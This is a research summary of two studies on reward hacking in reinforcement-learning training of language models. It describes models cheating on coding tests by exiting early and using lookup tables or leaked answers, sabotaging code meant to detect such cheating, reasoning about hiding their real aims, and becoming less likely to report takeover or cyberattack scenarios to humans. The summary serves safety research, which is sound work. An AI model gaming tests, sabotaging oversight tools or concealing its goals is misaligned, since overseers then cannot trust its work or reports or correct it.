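In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that the test software records a pass. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production runs, chosen because they were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for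 detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also reasoned about hiding its real aims in half of its responses to simple questions about its goals.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting was more effective. It reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated in over 99% of attempts. The researchers attribute the reduction to the model no longer associating cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules. The new prompt thus limited the flawed reward's effect on the model's behaviour in other situations, but left the reward as exploitable as before.

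This study includes comparison runs, which are usually missing from evidence gathered in production environments. It doesn't show how often ordinary production training has such effects, because the researchers told the model how to cheat and selected vulnerable environments.

Developers still find many openings for reward hacking. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of up to nine agents across 147 environments. Their audit of reward hacks covers leaked reference answers, solutions the model could recover from its surroundings, lookup tables in place of working programs, and tasks where a constant answer earned some reward.

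Zarov and colleagues also tracked behaviour that the rewards left out. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a doctored safety report declined. But in two of three test scenarios, one about a takeover and one about a cyberattack, the agents became less likely to report the problem to a human. Zarov and colleagues suspect that this happened because nothing in training rewarded reporting, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete objectives would predict. They have not yet tested this explanation by training a version that does reward reporting.
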